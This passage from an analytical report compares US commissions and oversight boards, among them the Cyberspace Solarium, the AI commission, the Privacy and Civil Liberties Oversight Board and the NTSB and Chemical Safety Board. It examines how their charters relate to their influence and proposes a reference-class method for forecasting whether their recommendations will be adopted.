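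Industry influenced Solarium too. Its staff held more than 160 meetings and briefings with industry leaders, and Montgomery estimated that 30% of the recommendations came from contacts with people outside government. But unlike the AI commission's charter, Solarium's gave eight of the 14 seats to legislators and officials. In *Mignon Clyburn Named to Artificial Intelligence Commission*, Multichannel News expected one sitting senator to join the AI commission, but the biographies from December 2018 do not include him.

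### Charter, conduct and timing

The membership clauses are the best candidate for a charter feature that affected results. Solarium's legislators and officials gave it direct access to the defence act and to agencies, and the 2018 law required their presence. The AI commission had to win that access by persuasion. It seems to have managed this fairly well, which suggests that reserved seats make adoption easier without being necessary for it. A forecaster in August 2018 could reasonably have given Solarium somewhat better odds for this reason. A likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.5 would raise a 31% chance for each main proposal to about 40%:

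0.31/0.69 × 1.5 = 0.67, which is a probability of about 0.40

The ratio is a judgement, and the deficit panel is a reminder that on a more partisan subject it could fall below 1.

The budgets seem to have mattered little. Solarium had less than half as much money as the AI commission, though free staff narrowed the gap, and there is at least as much evidence that it got results. The charter deadlines were almost useless for prediction, because both commissions were slow to start and the AI commission kept working for a year after its planned end.

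Much of what people credit for Solarium's success came after its charter was written. The staff chose to write bills, hold more than 80 public events and prepare a briefing book for the administration that took office in 2021. Two cyberattacks also helped. Hackers' use of SolarWinds software to enter federal agencies became public in December 2020, just after both chambers had passed the defence act, and an attack shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in May 2021. The attacks came too late to explain the 22 provisions in that act, but they may explain part of the rise in implemented recommendations from 18 in 2021 to 25 in 2022. Solarium, like Hart-Rudman, therefore had the benefit of a crisis for part of its two years as an agenda commission.

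Comparing commissions created by the same law doesn't control for their different subjects. The AI commission mostly asked for more money, more staff and faster use of a technology in which both parties wanted the United States to lead, and few people in Congress lose anything by agreeing to that. Several of Solarium's proposals moved power between agencies or committees. Even if adoption were equally well documented for both, a higher rate for the AI commission could mean only that it had asked for easier things.

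## The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a standing body that reviews whether US counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties. Congress gave it stronger rights to government records than it gives most commissions. Its charter has hardly changed since 2007, so its legal powers can't explain why its results have varied so much. In that time, the board had no members for more than four years, then helped to end a mass surveillance programme, and later shrank to a single member.

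### Two charters

The 9/11 Commission proposed the board. President Bush first responded in August 2004 by creating a group of about 20 serving officials under the deputy attorney general. It included the chief lawyers of the CIA and of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, so some members would have been reviewing programmes they had advised on. In December Congress created a separate board of five people from outside government, but put it inside the president's office.

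Congress rewrote the board's charter in August 2007. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared the two versions clause by clause. The current text is in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*.

| | 2004 charter | 2007 charter, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | President's office, under the president's general supervision | Independent agency in the executive branch |
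| Members | Five; the Senate confirms the chairman and vice chairman | Five; the Senate confirms all of them |
| Terms | None | Six years |
| Dismissal | Whenever the president chooses | Not mentioned |
| Party balance | No limit | At most three members from one party |
| Quorum | Three | Three |
| Agency records | Access, but the intelligence director or attorney general can refuse on security grounds | Access, including to classified records; agency heads must supply what the board needs |
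| Evidence from outsiders | The attorney general may help | The attorney general must issue a subpoena or explain a refusal within 30 days |
| Money | $1.5 million for the first year | $5 million authorised for 2008, rising to $10 million for 2011 |
| Reports | To Congress at least once a year | To Congress and the president at least twice a year |

The first board did not meet until March 2006, 15 months after the law passed. The White House had asked for only $750,000 for the year, and Congress doubled the sum, according to Relyea (2007), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Over the next 16 months, the board met 35 times and published a highly critical assessment of how the FBI used national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval.

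Administration officials made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report, including deleting a passage on programmes that intelligence officials thought might intrude on civil liberties. Lanny Davis, one of the five members, resigned in May 2007 and told Congress that independent oversight was impossible while the White House treated members as its staff. A reader of the 2004 charter could have predicted this interference, because the president supervised the board and could dismiss any of its members.

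In *Testimony of Alan Charles Raul* (2007), the board's vice chairman argued against making it independent. Raul expected an outside agency to lose easy access to senior officials and to learn about programmes only after they were running. He also warned that starting again could leave the government without a privacy board for perhaps the rest of Bush's term. He was defending his own board, but the gap lasted even longer than he warned.

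### Seats that nobody filled

The old board closed on 30 January 2008. President Bush nominated three people to the new one that February, but the Senate did not act on the nominations. President Obama nominated nobody until January 2011, when he named two people, too few for a quorum. He named three more that December, and the Senate confirmed four of the five in August 2012 (Hatch 2012, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). By then the board had been empty for 54 months, under presidents of both parties.

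The board lost funding as well as members. Congress had authorised about $30 million for fiscal years 2008 to 2011 but provided only $6 million, and then took back $2.5 million of that because the board wasn't operating.

The 2007 law directed the president and the Senate to fill the seats "in a timely manner" but set no deadline or penalty for delay. Each seat needed both a nomination and a Senate vote, so either side could keep it empty by doing nothing. By contrast, party leaders in Congress had appointed most of the 9/11 Commission without a confirmation vote. The number of approvals an appointments clause requires for each seat is probably more informative to a forecaster than the list of qualifications.

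The clause on terms made the delay worse. Terms ran from fixed dates even when a seat was empty, so Patricia Wald, one of the four members confirmed in August 2012, had a first term that ended the following January. Congress corrected this in 2022. Terms now begin on appointment, and members may stay up to a year after their terms expire.

### What the chairman controls

The four members confirmed in 2012 made a quorum, but the Senate had not yet confirmed David Medine, Obama's choice for chairman. The charter gave the chairman the power to hire staff and set their pay, under rules the board agreed on, so the other members could meet and vote but could not appoint an executive director. Congress did not fix this until 2018, when it let the remaining members use the chairman's hiring power if they all agree.

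The chairman is the board's only full-time member. The others are paid by the day, so they depend heavily on a staff the chairman chose. They have some checks on the chairman, since a majority of members can call a meeting and only a majority can ask the attorney general for a subpoena.

When a charter like this gives the chair control of the staff, the forecast depends heavily on who the chair is, how soon the post is filled, and what happens when it falls vacant. A chair can choose to share power, as Thomas Kean did on the 9/11 Commission, but the other members can't count on that.

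### The 2014 reports

In June 2013 the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden began leaking documents about American surveillance. Congress and Obama asked the board to examine two of the programmes. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed it to collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. The board published a report on each programme in 2014.

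The board's first recommendation on Section 215 was to end the bulk collection. Common Dreams (2015) noted that the board's own review still marked this as "Not implemented" in early 2015, although legislation was pending. Later that year a federal appeals court agreed with the board that the statute did not authorise the programme, and in June Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended it. The main recommendation therefore succeeded on Tama's two-year test but would have failed a one-year test.

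It is harder to say how much of this the board caused. In the Brennan Center's *Brief of Members of Congress as Amici Curiae in Support of Appellees* (2025), some members of Congress called the report instrumental, but they were writing to defend the board in court. Snowden's leaks had already produced lawsuits and bills. The board probably made the legal case against the programme more respectable, because its members, unlike most critics, had seen the classified record.

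The Section 702 report led to no comparable change, but it gave judges facts they could not easily get elsewhere. One appeals court said that many of the procedures were still secret and that it had taken its description of the programme largely from the board's report.

Raul was partly right about access. The board examined both programmes only after they were well established, but it learned enough to describe them in detail. Congress later narrowed the board's right to information slightly, with a 2015 amendment that excludes covert actions.

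In 2010, the board did nothing under almost the same charter it had in 2014. By then, the board had members, a scandal in the area it oversees, and a request from both Congress and the president. Someone forecasting from the 2007 charter would have had to predict all three.

### Below three members

The board lost its quorum again in early 2017. Before James Dempsey and Wald left, members hurried to finish several classified reports, including one on the CIA, according to emails described in The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). At another point the only members were two Democrats, according to a colleague whom Hendrix quotes in *Watching the Watchers*.

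A quorum of three out of five looks easy to maintain. If each seat were filled 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of having at least three members would be:

10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ = 0.94

The board's actual record is much worse than the simple model predicts. It lacked a quorum for at least 69 of the 219 months between January 2008 and April 2026, or 32%. The true share is higher, because this count includes only the 54 months before August 2012 and the 15 months after January 2025. The model fails because seats do not empty independently. Presidents nominate people in batches, the Senate delays several at once, and a president can dismiss several members on the same day.

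A forecaster might start by assuming that a standing body with similar rules has about a one-third chance of lacking a quorum on any given future date. This estimate is rough because it comes from one board with a few long gaps. If a body already lacks a quorum, the chance that it will still lack one a year later should be much higher.

In October 2024, shortly before it lost its quorum, the board adopted rules that allow staff reports to continue without one.

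### The removals of 2025

The board's three Democrats were Sharon Bradford Franklin, who was the chair, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc. They were asked to resign on 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump took office. They refused, and Trump dismissed them on 27 January. One Republican seat was already vacant, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Fires Democrats from Privacy Oversight Board* (2025), so only Beth Williams remained.

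The limit on party membership did not help, because it only prevents a president from appointing more than three members of one party. A board with one Republican and four empty seats complies with it.

Williams was still the only member in April 2026, when the board published a new report supporting the Section 702 surveillance powers. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat and longtime critic of the programme, dismissed it as the work of a former Trump appointee. A spokesperson told Nextgov that the board was continuing to issue staff reports under the 2024 rules (*Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026).

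The rules therefore kept the board producing reports, but a staff report issued under one member carries less weight than one debated by five members from two parties. The question "Will the board publish a report on Section 702 by the end of April 2026?" would have resolved yes, so a forecaster interested in independent oversight should instead ask whether a quorum will adopt the report.

LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025. Winning would have restored the quorum, because they and Williams made three members. On 21 May, Judge Reggie Walton ruled that Trump had dismissed them unlawfully. The charter states no limit on dismissal, but Walton inferred one from the board's purpose and structure, including the six-year terms and Congress's deletion of the clause that had let the president dismiss members at will. On appeal, the Justice Department argued that Congress would hardly have created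 such a limit without writing it down, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025).

Six weeks after Walton's ruling, three D.C. Circuit judges suspended it in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The stay was a bad sign for the members, because courts grant stays partly based on how likely the appeal is to succeed. In October the court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a dispute about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law.

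### What independence is worth after *Slaughter*

The Supreme Court decided that dispute, *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026. Trump had fired the FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without claiming any of the grounds the FTC's statute requires, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a 6–3 majority, held the restriction unconstitutional. According to DLA Piper (2026), he reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must be able to supervise and remove the officers who exercise it.

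The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect commissioners from dismissal without cause. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* explains that Congress can no longer give that protection to members of agencies that exercise executive power. The Court treated the Federal Reserve as a separate case and left in place an injunction that kept Lisa Cook, one of its governors, in office.

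The privacy board's members would now have to show both that Congress limited their dismissal and that such a limit is constitutional for a body that only reviews and advises. Their position on the first point is weaker than Slaughter's, because her statute had an explicit clause. They have a better argument on the second, since the board cannot make rules or punish anyone. Roberts accepted that some offices carry no executive power, but his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The privacy board's own statute calls it an agency within the executive branch.

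If a forecaster gave the members a 40% chance on the first point and a 30% chance on the second after winning the first, their overall chance would be:

0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

These are judgements, but the probability is low because two wins are required. Even a win might not last, because LeBlanc's term ends in January 2028.

Before these rulings, a clause that protected members from dismissal was evidence that a body could criticise a president and survive. In a new executive agency's charter, it is now weak evidence, and the word "independent" is even weaker. LeBlanc and Felten argued that members who can be fired at will would fear to criticise the executive branch, Newsday reported. If they were right, some of the damage will be milder reports from boards that still have all their members.

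Other parts of a charter still offer some protection. A temporary commission may finish its work before a president turns against it. Congress can also place a body in the legislative branch, as it did with the 9/11 Commission, where the reasoning in *Slaughter* applies less directly. For a permanent board inside the executive branch, a forecaster should assume that the president can dismiss a majority of its members at any time, and check whether the remaining members could still obtain records, hire staff and publish.

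## The transport and chemical accident boards

Few temporary commissions have had strong information rights, and fewer still could require a response to their recommendations, so studies of commissions can't show whether either power matters. Two permanent American accident investigators have both powers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants. Congress modelled it on the NTSB, according to The Vindicator's *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. Neither board can order safety changes, so both depend on persuading regulators and companies to make them.

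### Similar powers, different means

The NTSB's legal terms below come from the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, and those of the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) come from its *Legislative Authority*. The figures for money and staff come from the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) and from The Vindicator.

| | NTSB | CSB |
|---|---|---|
| Began work | 1967 | 1998 |
| Independence from regulators | Inside the Transportation Department until 1974, separate since | Separate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Labor Department |
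| Members | Five, with Senate confirmation and five-year terms | Same |
| When a term expires | Member may stay until a successor starts | No provision for staying |
| Sites and records | May enter accident sites and inspect records | Same |
| Witnesses | Subpoenas | Subpoenas, and orders to answer questions in writing |
| Who must answer a recommendation | Transportation secretary | EPA administrator and labor secretary |
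| Time limit | 90 days | 180 days |
| What the answer must contain | Full, partial or no acceptance, with a timetable or reasons | Whether a rule or order will follow, with reasons for any refusal |
| Money | $145 million | About $14 million |
| Staff | 416 | Fewer than 50 |

Both boards can demand evidence on their own authority, whereas the privacy board has to ask the attorney general for a subpoena. The CSB's statute also bars courts from using its findings in damages suits, which gives a company one less reason to resist an investigation.

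The duty to reply to NTSB recommendations is stricter. The board must publish every recommendation it makes to the transportation secretary, and every reply, in a free online database. Each year the secretary must tell Congress which airline recommendations remain unfinished and explain any missed dates. Congress added the current version of that yearly report in 2010 and the database in 2024, so neither was in the original charter.

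The clause that lets members stay on after their terms expire kept most of the NTSB's seats filled in April 2026. The board had four of its five members, but two of their terms had already ended, one of them in December 2023. Without the clause, it would have had only two members. The CSB had only two in November 2025, and the EPA Office of Inspector General (2026) listed this as one of that board's two main management challenges.

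### Information rights in use

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990, but the board began work only in 1998, according to its *Accidental Release Reporting* (2020), so nobody could use its powers for eight years. The statute required the board to advise EPA on accident-prevention rules by November 1992, a year before EPA was due to issue them.

Congress also told the CSB to write a rule requiring companies to report accidental releases. An inspector general urged the board to write the rule in 2004, but the board did not issue it until 2020. A forecaster who finds an incident-reporting clause in a charter, including one on reporting AI incidents to the US government, should check who must write the rule and by when.

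When investigators use such rights, they can establish facts that outsiders could not. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The NTSB found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel, and that workers had opened the panel without recording it as required, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The investigation led to 19 new recommendations to Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

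A right to obtain records doesn't help if the records were never made. After a streetcar derailed in Somerville, Massachusetts, in October 2024, the NTSB could not determine why its operator had passed a red signal, because the vehicle had no cameras. The transit agency began installing cameras the following April, after investigators had stressed their benefits. The NTSB calls a change like this, made without a formal recommendation, a "safety action". In 2025 it counted 356 safety actions and 131 new recommendations. Some of those actions may have begun independently of an investigation, but a count of accepted recommendations would not include any of them.

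### What the success rates measure

The NTSB reports that recipients have carried out the recommended action for 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. A counter on the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) website shows 932 of 1,061 recommendations closed, or 88%. Unlike the NTSB's figure, the CSB's includes recommendations closed for any reason, including refusal. Facilities Management Advisor quoted a 2025 news report that took an earlier CSB figure of 87% to mean that industry had typically made the necessary changes.

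An older breakdown, the Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Statistics* for January 2017, allows a fairer comparison. The board had issued 788 recommendations and closed 599. It judged the action acceptable in 523 of those cases, including those where the recipient met the same aim another way or did more than the board had asked. In 23 cases the recipient acted unacceptably or never replied. The other 53 no longer applied, or the board had reconsidered or replaced them.

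| Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|
| Closed, out of all issued | 599 / 788 = 76% |
| Acceptable, out of all issued | 523 / 788 = 66% |
| Acceptable, out of all closed | 523 / 599 = 87% |
| Acceptable, out of those closed as acceptable or unacceptable | 523 / 546 = 96% |

The CSB's 87% is most comparable to the NTSB's 82%. As a share of all recommendations issued, the NTSB's figure is about 68%, or slightly more, since it has closed "over" 13,000 of some 15,700. The comparison is rough because the NTSB counts a recommendation once when issuing it and once per recipient when closing it. Still, on these measures the CSB does about as well as the NTSB, which has ten times its budget.

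Both boards' rates make them look more effective than they are, mainly because each board chooses what to ask for and then grades the response. After a ship's anchor struck an oil pipeline off California in 2021, the NTSB asked the pipeline regulator to publish a bulletin encouraging companies to adopt safety management systems, and the regulator did so in March 2025. In the NTSB's rate, this counts as much as a rule requiring such systems would have. The NTSB's staff also try to write recommendations that recipients can act on. This is sensible, but it raises the rate, just as the Cyberspace Solarium Commission raised its own by leaving out contentious proposals.

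Difficult recommendations can stay open for years, and the NTSB's rate excludes them while they are open. The CSB may also keep a refused recommendation open if it thinks more persuasion could work, according to definitions published by the compliance firm J. J. Keller. In 2017 it had 17 open recommendations with unacceptable responses. Counting them as failures would lower its rate only from 87% to 85%, so this bias was small. Nobody has measured how many recipients would have made the same change without a recommendation, and that number could be large after a fatal explosion or crash.

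The NTSB's 82% is also a running total since 1967, so it hardly responds to recent events. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* gave almost the same rate when the board had issued about 12,100 recommendations. The annual report has the board closing 125 in 2025. If it closed 125 a year and every recipient refused, the total after four years would still be:

(0.82 × 13,000) / 13,500 = 79%

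Annual figures are more informative, but published counts for the same year can differ. For 2025, the annual report lists 113 acceptable and 12 unacceptable closures, while the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page, as updated in August 2026, lists 67 and 9, although both describe the same counting method.

### A helicopter route and a storage tank

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators soon found that a helicopter route passed too close to aircraft using one of the runways. On 7 March, 37 days after the crash, the NTSB sent the FAA two urgent recommendations. The transportation secretary acted on them immediately, according to the NTSB. The 90-day legal deadline can hardly explain that speed. After so many deaths and so much national attention, the secretary might well have restricted the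 route without any recommendation.

The NTSB also made harder requests after the same accident. Its final report in January 2026 made 50 recommendations, and the board wants Congress to require equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. Simulations suggested that this equipment could have warned the pilots 59 seconds before the collision, according to AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*. The Senate passed one bill in December 2025 and the House passed a different one in April 2026, according to Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*. The two chambers still had not agreed in late July, when the NTSB's chairwoman issued a public statement about the recommendations that remained open (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

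The CSB has waited much longer for some changes. In July 2001 a tank of sulfuric acid exploded at a refinery in Delaware City, killing a worker. The board asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department's safety regulator, to extend its main rule on preventing chemical disasters to storage tanks connected to equipment the rule already covered. In July 2013 the CSB called a public meeting to review OSHA's responses to several recommendations, according to testimony the board published. More than ten years after the explosion OSHA had not made the change, though it was considering one, the trade magazine ISHN reported.

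### When the deadline passes

Congress gave OSHA and EPA 180 days to answer the CSB but set no specific penalty for failing to do so. On 21 September 2002, the board asked OSHA to regulate reactive chemicals, which can explode or give off toxic gas when they mix or overheat. An answer was due around 20 March 2003, but OSHA had sent none by 4 April, and EHS Today's *OSHA Misses Reactive Chemical Deadline* (2003) predicted no penalties. OSHA had removed a revision of the rule from its agenda in May 2001, 16 months before the board's request. That decision predicted the outcome much better than the duty to reply did.

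In three accidents in 2019, workers could not safely reach the valves that would have stopped chemicals feeding a fire. In July 2024 the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) recommended that EPA require plants to consider valves that workers can close from a distance, and it sent OSHA a recommendation on the same subject. The answers were due in January 2025. Both recommendations were still open in November 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026). The agencies may have replied, since a recommendation can stay open after an answer. But EPA had meanwhile proposed loosening the accident-prevention rule that the CSB wanted it to strengthen.

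Companies have no such duty under either statute, and publicity is an unreliable substitute. In August 2025 the CSB publicly criticised Didion Milling for taking no action on nine recommendations from a 2017 accident. Within a month the company had told the board that it had carried them out or intended to (Coyle, *CSB Updated the Status of 15 Incident Recommendations*, 2025). Yenkin-Majestic, whose Ohio plant had a fatal explosion in 2021, ignored the board's letters, including one sent after the company pleaded guilty to a federal crime (Occupational Health & Safety, *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations*, 2026).

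Some recipients eventually act even without a duty to reply. In March 2026 the CSB closed a recommendation it had made to California's governor and legislature after a 2012 refinery fire, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2026).

### Other reasons the boards differ

The contrast between the helicopter route and the storage tank could have little to do with the boards' charters. Air crashes attract far more attention than chemical accidents, which mostly hurt workers and people who live near the plant. The NTSB counted more than 680,000 news articles and broadcast segments that mentioned it in the year to September 2025. But even with that attention, Congress did not require the cockpit equipment in the first 18 months after the Washington collision.

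The regulators' powers probably matter more. The FAA runs the airspace and can close a route on its own authority, while OSHA and EPA usually need a formal rule, which takes years and gives industry many chances to object. The NTSB's own record fits this explanation, since the route changed quickly and the equipment requirement stalled.

Aviation is also easier to change because one manufacturer can reach every operator of its aircraft. In September 2022 a missing lock ring let part of the tail control unscrew on a de Havilland Otter seaplane, which crashed in Washington state, killing all ten people aboard. The manufacturer rewrote its maintenance manual, and the NTSB closed three recommendations in April 2026. The CSB more often has to persuade companies one at a time, or ask a trade association to change its guidance.

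The receiving department's priorities also matter. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood Announces More NTSB Recommendations Completed in 2010* (2012) credited a rise in completed recommendations to the secretary's emphasis on safety. This is weak evidence because the department was praising its own head. Congress also strengthened the reporting duty in August 2010, though probably too late to explain much of that year's total.

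The EPA Office of Inspector General (2012) audited what impeded the Chemical Safety Board's (CSB) recommendations and concluded that the board should improve its process for handling them. According to the CSB's *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026), the board later built up a backlog of investigations and has since cleared it, issuing 161 recommendations in the process.

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) also has to keep defending its existence. The White House argues that it duplicates the work of EPA and OSHA. Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, told The Vindicator that those agencies mainly check whether a company broke existing rules, while the CSB looks for causes that the rules may not cover. The board's *Budget Request FY 2027* includes the president's proposal to give it $0. This was the sixth attempt to close the board across President Trump's two terms, and Congress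 had approved none of them, according to Safety+Health's *‘What does improve safety is people,’ Chemical Safety Board member says*. But in May 2026 a House subcommittee approved a cut of more than 41%, which would leave the board a little over $8 million. For fiscal 2027 the president requested $187 million for the NTSB, including $42 million to move its headquarters. The two boards' statutes are too similar to explain such different treatment.

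The CSB was still operating in November 2026. A company or regulator that expects it to close has less reason to answer its letters, so the threats to close it may reduce its influence even if Congress keeps rejecting them.

### How much weight the two powers deserve

The two boards show that information rights help investigators find out what happened, but that a regulator can accept the facts and still leave its rules unchanged. Because both boards have nearly the same rights, comparing them cannot show how much those rights add to influence. For a body that has to investigate companies, a lack of information rights should lower a forecast of its influence considerably, while having them should raise it much less.

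The duty to reply allows a slightly better test, because only some recipients have it. In the year to September 2025, federal agencies received 56 of the NTSB's 138 new recommendations (41%) and accounted for 44 of its 79 acceptable closures (56%). The difference is consistent with a benefit from the duty to reply, but most of the closed recommendations date from earlier years, when the federal share may have been different. The transportation secretary's duty also doesn't cover some federal recipients, such as the Coast Guard.

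*Up in the Air*, a journalistic investigation by the Arnolt Center, found that nearly 25% of the NTSB's recommendations to the FAA since 2000 had ended in unacceptable action or been replaced by a new one after a later crash. The FAA is part of the department with the strictest duty to reply, yet it appears to do no better than recipients in general. This may be because regulators receive recommendations that are harder to carry out.

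This evidence supports a likelihood ratio for adoption of perhaps 1.2 for a duty to reply, which would raise a forecast of 40% to only 44%. The duty should raise the chance of a written answer much more, and a dated answer with reasons makes a forecast easier to score.

The NTSB's early records may allow a stronger test. The duty to reply dates from a law signed in January 1975, so someone could compare how the Transportation Department treated recommendations before and after it. The comparison would still be flawed, because the same law took the board out of the department.

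## From charter to probability

The table below compares the eight past bodies. The money and staff figures for the two accident boards are recent, because the boards have changed so much since they were founded.

| Body | Recent crisis | Creator | Deadline | Money | Staff | Information rights | Members | Reporting duty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 Commission | Yes | Congress | 18 months | $3 million, later about $15 million | Grew to nearly 80 | Subpoenas | 10 outsiders, at most five from one party | Findings and recommendations | Main proposal became law within five months |
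| Financial crisis inquiry | Yes | Congress | 19 months | Open-ended | No number | Subpoenas, with Republican consent | 10 outsiders, six chosen by Democrats | Findings only | No visible effect on the 2010 reform law |
| Deficit panel | No | President | 9 months | $500,000 a year | Four posts | No subpoenas | 18, including 12 legislators | 14 votes needed for a report | Package fell three votes short; later plans drew on it |
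| Solarium | No | Congress | Reported after 19 months | $4 million | Agencies lent staff free | Hardly needed | 14, including four legislators and four officials | A strategy and the laws it required | 22 provisions became law within nine months |
| AI commission | No | Congress | October 2020, missed by five months | $10 million | No comparable figure | Hardly needed | 15, several from technology companies | Annual reports | Many proposals in law, share unknown |
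| Privacy board | No | Congress | None | $5 million authorised for 2008 | Chosen by the chairman | Agency records | Five, all needing Senate votes | Twice a year | Empty until 2012; main proposal adopted in 2015 |
| NTSB | New accidents all the time | Congress | None | $145 million | 416 | Subpoenas and site access | Five, all needing Senate votes | Transportation secretary must reply in 90 days | 82% of closed recommendations carried out |
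| Chemical Safety Board | New accidents all the time | Congress | None | About $14 million | Fewer than 50 | Subpoenas and site access | Five, all needing Senate votes | Two agencies must reply in 180 days | Idle until 1998; 87% of closed recommendations acceptable by 2017 |

Successful and failed commissions share several features that look important. The 9/11 Commission and the financial crisis inquiry had almost the same subpoena power. Tonckens and Szilagyi describe another failure with that power, the Moynihan Commission on government secrecy, whose chairman could issue subpoenas alone. The press praised its work, but Congress took little interest and the White House largely ignored it. Serving legislators sat on both Solarium and the deficit panel. One clear success and one clear failure each followed a crisis, and their deadlines differed by only a month. Money and staff don't distinguish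 the successes from the failures either.

The features most likely to separate them are more mundane. The privacy board and the Chemical Safety Board both did nothing for years after Congress created them, and every seat on both needed a presidential nomination and a Senate vote. The financial crisis inquiry was not instructed to recommend anything, and its report was due after the law was likely to pass. The deficit panel needed a supermajority on a subject that divided the parties. But each explanation rests on one or two cases.

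Some features are too rare among the eight bodies to judge. Only the accident boards could require a reply, only Solarium reserved seats for serving officials, and the president created only the deficit panel. Tama's study of 51 cases found that creation by the executive is an advantage, and that result deserves more weight than the single case here, which suggests it is a handicap.

### Five steps to a forecast

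This procedure is a version of reference class forecasting, which planners use mainly to estimate the costs of large construction projects. Someone planning a railway usually adds up the expected cost of each tunnel and station, and the total tends to be too low. Reference class forecasting starts from how far similar railways went over budget and then adjusts for clear differences. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people neglect the records of similar cases when they know a lot about the current one. People reading a charter are prone to the same mistake, because it's easy to imagine how a well-designed commission will succeed.

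1. Write a question with a closing date and a rule for resolving it. For example: "Within four years of the body's founding, will Congress or the president have at least partly adopted its main recommendation?" The rule could define the main recommendation as the one that most news reports mention in the week after publication. It should also resolve as no if the body makes no recommendation, and it needs a fallback for reports without an obvious main proposal. William Webster, a former head of the FBI and the CIA, blamed one commission's lack of influence on not having "one big recommendation", as Dahl notes in Holsti and colleagues. If the question is about implementation, the kind of proposal matters too, because Hastedt expects reorganisations to be much harder to carry out than changes to budgets or personnel.

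2. Choose a reference class, and a second one as a check. Tama's commissions are a natural first class for an American advisory body. Light (2013), in *Investigations Done Right and Wrong*, provides a second. He listed the 100 most significant investigations of federal failures between 1945 and 2012, about a quarter of them by commissions and the rest by congressional committees. He judged that 16 had a great deal of impact, 24 a fair amount, 31 some, and 29 little or none.

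3. Take a base rate for the outcome in the question. From Tama's figures, this is about 50% for a main proposal from an executive commission after a crisis and 31% for one without a crisis. For a congressional commission after a crisis, 40% is a reasonable guess. These are average shares of proposals, so they suit a question about a single proposal. Light's figures give 40% for at least a fair amount of impact, although he chose investigations that were already significant, which probably raises the rate.

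Tama studied only commissions that reported, so the forecaster must also estimate the chance that the new body will report in time. All five temporary commissions in the table finished their work, but two of the three boards did nothing in their first four years. Reasonable guesses are 95% for a temporary commission whose members don't need Senate confirmation and 60% for a board whose members all need it.

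4. Convert the base rate to odds and multiply by a small number for each relevant charter feature. Then convert back and multiply by the chance of reporting in time. The multipliers below are judgements, since nobody has estimated them from data.

| Charter feature | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Asks for findings but no recommendations | 0.3 |
| Rules that make agreement between the parties unlikely | 0.6 |
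| Seats for legislators or officials, on a subject that does not divide the parties | 1.5 |
| An enforceable right to facts that others hold and that the decision depends on | 1.2 |
| A duty to reply | 1.2 |
| Size of budget or staff; subpoena power without such a need | 1 |

5. List in advance the early signals that should change the forecast, and by how much. Light thinks that an investigation's first moments give a glimpse of its quality, through a commitment to the facts, a tough chairman, and a budget and staff equal to the task. Much of FDD's advice to commissions also concerns choices made after the founding, such as hiring staff with experience in Congress.

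The values for the last step are rough, and most of them are also judgements. If the body has no quorum or no money after six months, the forecaster might halve the chance that it reports in time. If it asks for extra money and gets it, as the 9/11 Commission did, the forecaster might multiply the odds by 1.5. A first refusal of information is weaker evidence than it seems, because officials resisted even the 9/11 Commission. A multiplier of 0.8 is reasonable if the body lets the refusal stand for three months, and about 0.3 if lawmakers settle the question before the report arrives. A new disaster related to the body's subject might justify a multiplier of 3, which would raise a 31% forecast to 57%.

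Whether the commission's report is unanimous is the only signal whose multiplier is based on data. In Tama's data, the adoption rate was about one-half after unanimous reports, about one-third after reports with dissents, and about 44% overall. Dividing each group's odds of adoption by the overall odds gives a multiplier of 1.25 for unanimity and about 0.6 for dissent.

### A forecast for the privacy board in 2007

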